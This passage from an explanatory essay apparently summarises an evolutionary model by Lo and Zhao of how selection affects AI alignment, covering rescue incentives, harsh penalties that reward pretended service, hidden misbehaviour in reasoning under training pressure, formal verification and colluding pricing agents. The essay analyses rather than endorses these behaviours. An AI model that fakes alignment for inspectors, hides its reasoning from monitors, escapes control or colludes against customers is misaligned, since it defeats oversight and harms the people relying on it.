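where *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up, and *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. In the invented case, alignment disappears once *a* reaches 56%. In an example of Lo and Zhao's, with failures in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, it disappears at about 20%.

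The formula implies a conflict between making AI dependable and making it kind. If better engineering cut the risk of a shared failure from 10% to 1%, the optimal aligned share in the hypothetical example would fall from 49% to 4%, because a lineage that seldom fails gains little from insuring against failure.

Competition can weaken both conditions. A lineage that can spend resources on its own backups will do so once they protect it better than serving people does, and selection then switches abruptly from favouring service to favouring backups. Even if technology doesn't improve, a growing number of AI systems may have to share a fixed amount of human help, until each system's share is too small to be worth earning. Checking which systems deserve help also takes work, and people who leave it to others still get much of the benefit.

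The record so far doesn't suggest that people are good at this kind of targeting. Nearly all of CrowdStrike's customers stayed after its outage, and AI developers lost few customers, if any, after their agents broke into other companies. The comparisons are loose, because nobody in either case faced losing most of their systems, but both cases look more like restoring everyone than rewarding those who were careful.

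Ordinary payment works better than rescue. Lo and Zhao find that if people reward aligned copies in normal times, and the extra reward makes up for what the copies lose by helping, selection favours full alignment no matter how rare failures are. Customers already do something like this when they pay for a service. The insurance matters mainly for help that nobody buys, such as avoiding harm to strangers, and a government could pay for some of that.

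Selection might also favour some alignment but less than people need. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of plausible values in a version of the model without rewards in normal times. The aligned share was high enough for people in only 2.4% of them. With a normal-time reward of 20%, this rose to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because nobody has measured the quantities involved, including how often a whole lineage fails at once. The model also treats AI systems as reproducing directly, whereas today companies decide what to copy. It is most useful for working out which incentives would have to hold if AI systems did begin to reproduce directly.

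### Penalties that reward pretence

People can also restrict the systems that don't serve them, for example by denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao show why making such penalties as harsh as possible can backfire when the people in charge sometimes misjudge a system.

In their example, a system grows 10% more slowly if it serves people, 15% more slowly if it pretends to serve them, and 20% more slowly if it escapes human control. Inspectors always believe the pretenders and misjudge one in ten of the other systems. The table shows how fast each type spreads, where 1 is the speed of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

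| Penalty | Self-directed | Serves people | Pretends to | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 10% of growth | **0.91** | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Lose 30% | 0.73 | **0.87** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Lose 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

Honest service outcompetes pretending only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a system loses less by taking the penalty than by avoiding it. Above it, honest systems that inspectors misjudge lose so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

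Better inspection widens that range. If inspectors misjudged fewer than about one honest system in 18, honest service would beat pretence even under the harshest penalty. Surprise checks, or anything else that made pretending harder, would also help. Regulators who can't judge systems accurately should therefore improve inspections before raising fines.

Real systems have already shown something like this behaviour. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and continued it. They learned this through training in one developer's laboratory rather than through competition between lineages, but both processes keep whatever scores well.

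Good behaviour may also fade once controls end. If serving people makes a fully aligned lineage 5% smaller each generation relative to a self-directed one, with no offsetting benefit, its relative size falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations. At two AI generations a year, that would take 25 years.

### Proving good conduct

Pretence works because inspectors see only some of a system's behaviour. For certain programs, formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that the program obeys a stated rule in every possible situation, including untested ones. Such a proof can be very hard to find, but a computer can usually check it quickly, so other people needn't trust whoever wrote it.

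Some computer scientists hope that proofs of honesty could make good conduct an evolutionary advantage for AI systems. Suppose an AI agent is choosing a partner for a deal that earns it $10 if the partner is honest and loses it $100 if the partner cheats. If 5% of possible partners cheat, a deal with a random partner is worth $4.50 on average, while a deal with one that can prove its honesty is worth $10, so the honest partner can charge up to $5.50 more. If 10% cheat, a deal with a random partner loses $1 on average, so only partners with proofs get any business. Proofs would thus solve Akerlof's lemons problem, in which good sellers leave the market because buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

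The method already works for small, precisely defined tasks. Major web browsers use encryption code from Fiat Cryptography, a tool whose designers proved that it generates only code that computes the right mathematical functions. A related tool, CryptOpt, makes random changes to such code, keeps the fastest version, and then has a verified checker confirm the result is still correct. Selection for speed reduced accuracy in poliovirus, but it can't do so here because an incorrect program fails the check however fast it is.

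Proving anything comparable about a large language model is much harder. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to write "treats customers fairly" as a mathematical statement. A more realistic approach is to put verified software around an unverified model. A company could prove that its refund system never pays more than the customer paid, whatever the model inside it recommends. That limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't show that any particular refund is deserved.

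Being able to prove how it will behave also gives an AI system an advantage only if its partners want that behaviour. Two pricing agents could prove to each other that neither will undercut the other, which would make their cartel more dependable than an informal agreement could. Their customers would be better off if the agents couldn't trust each other.

### Reliable for whom?

The value of a reliable AI system to people other than its owner depends on the task the owner sets it. Suppose an insurer sets a system to refuse 500 of every 10,000 valid claims, hoping that most patients won't appeal. A system that follows this policy 90% of the time refuses 450 of them, while one that follows it 99.9% of the time refuses almost all 500. The insurer would pay more for the second system, and AI companies competing for its business would supply it.

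Better accuracy, copying or error correction wouldn't help those patients, because the system isn't making an error. They need some influence over the system's task, through a law against the policy, a court that awards damages, or an employer who chooses a different insurer. Reliability can help them get that influence, because a consistent system refuses the same kind of claim every time, and a lawyer who obtains the records can show the pattern to a judge. An erratic system's refusals look like scattered mistakes.
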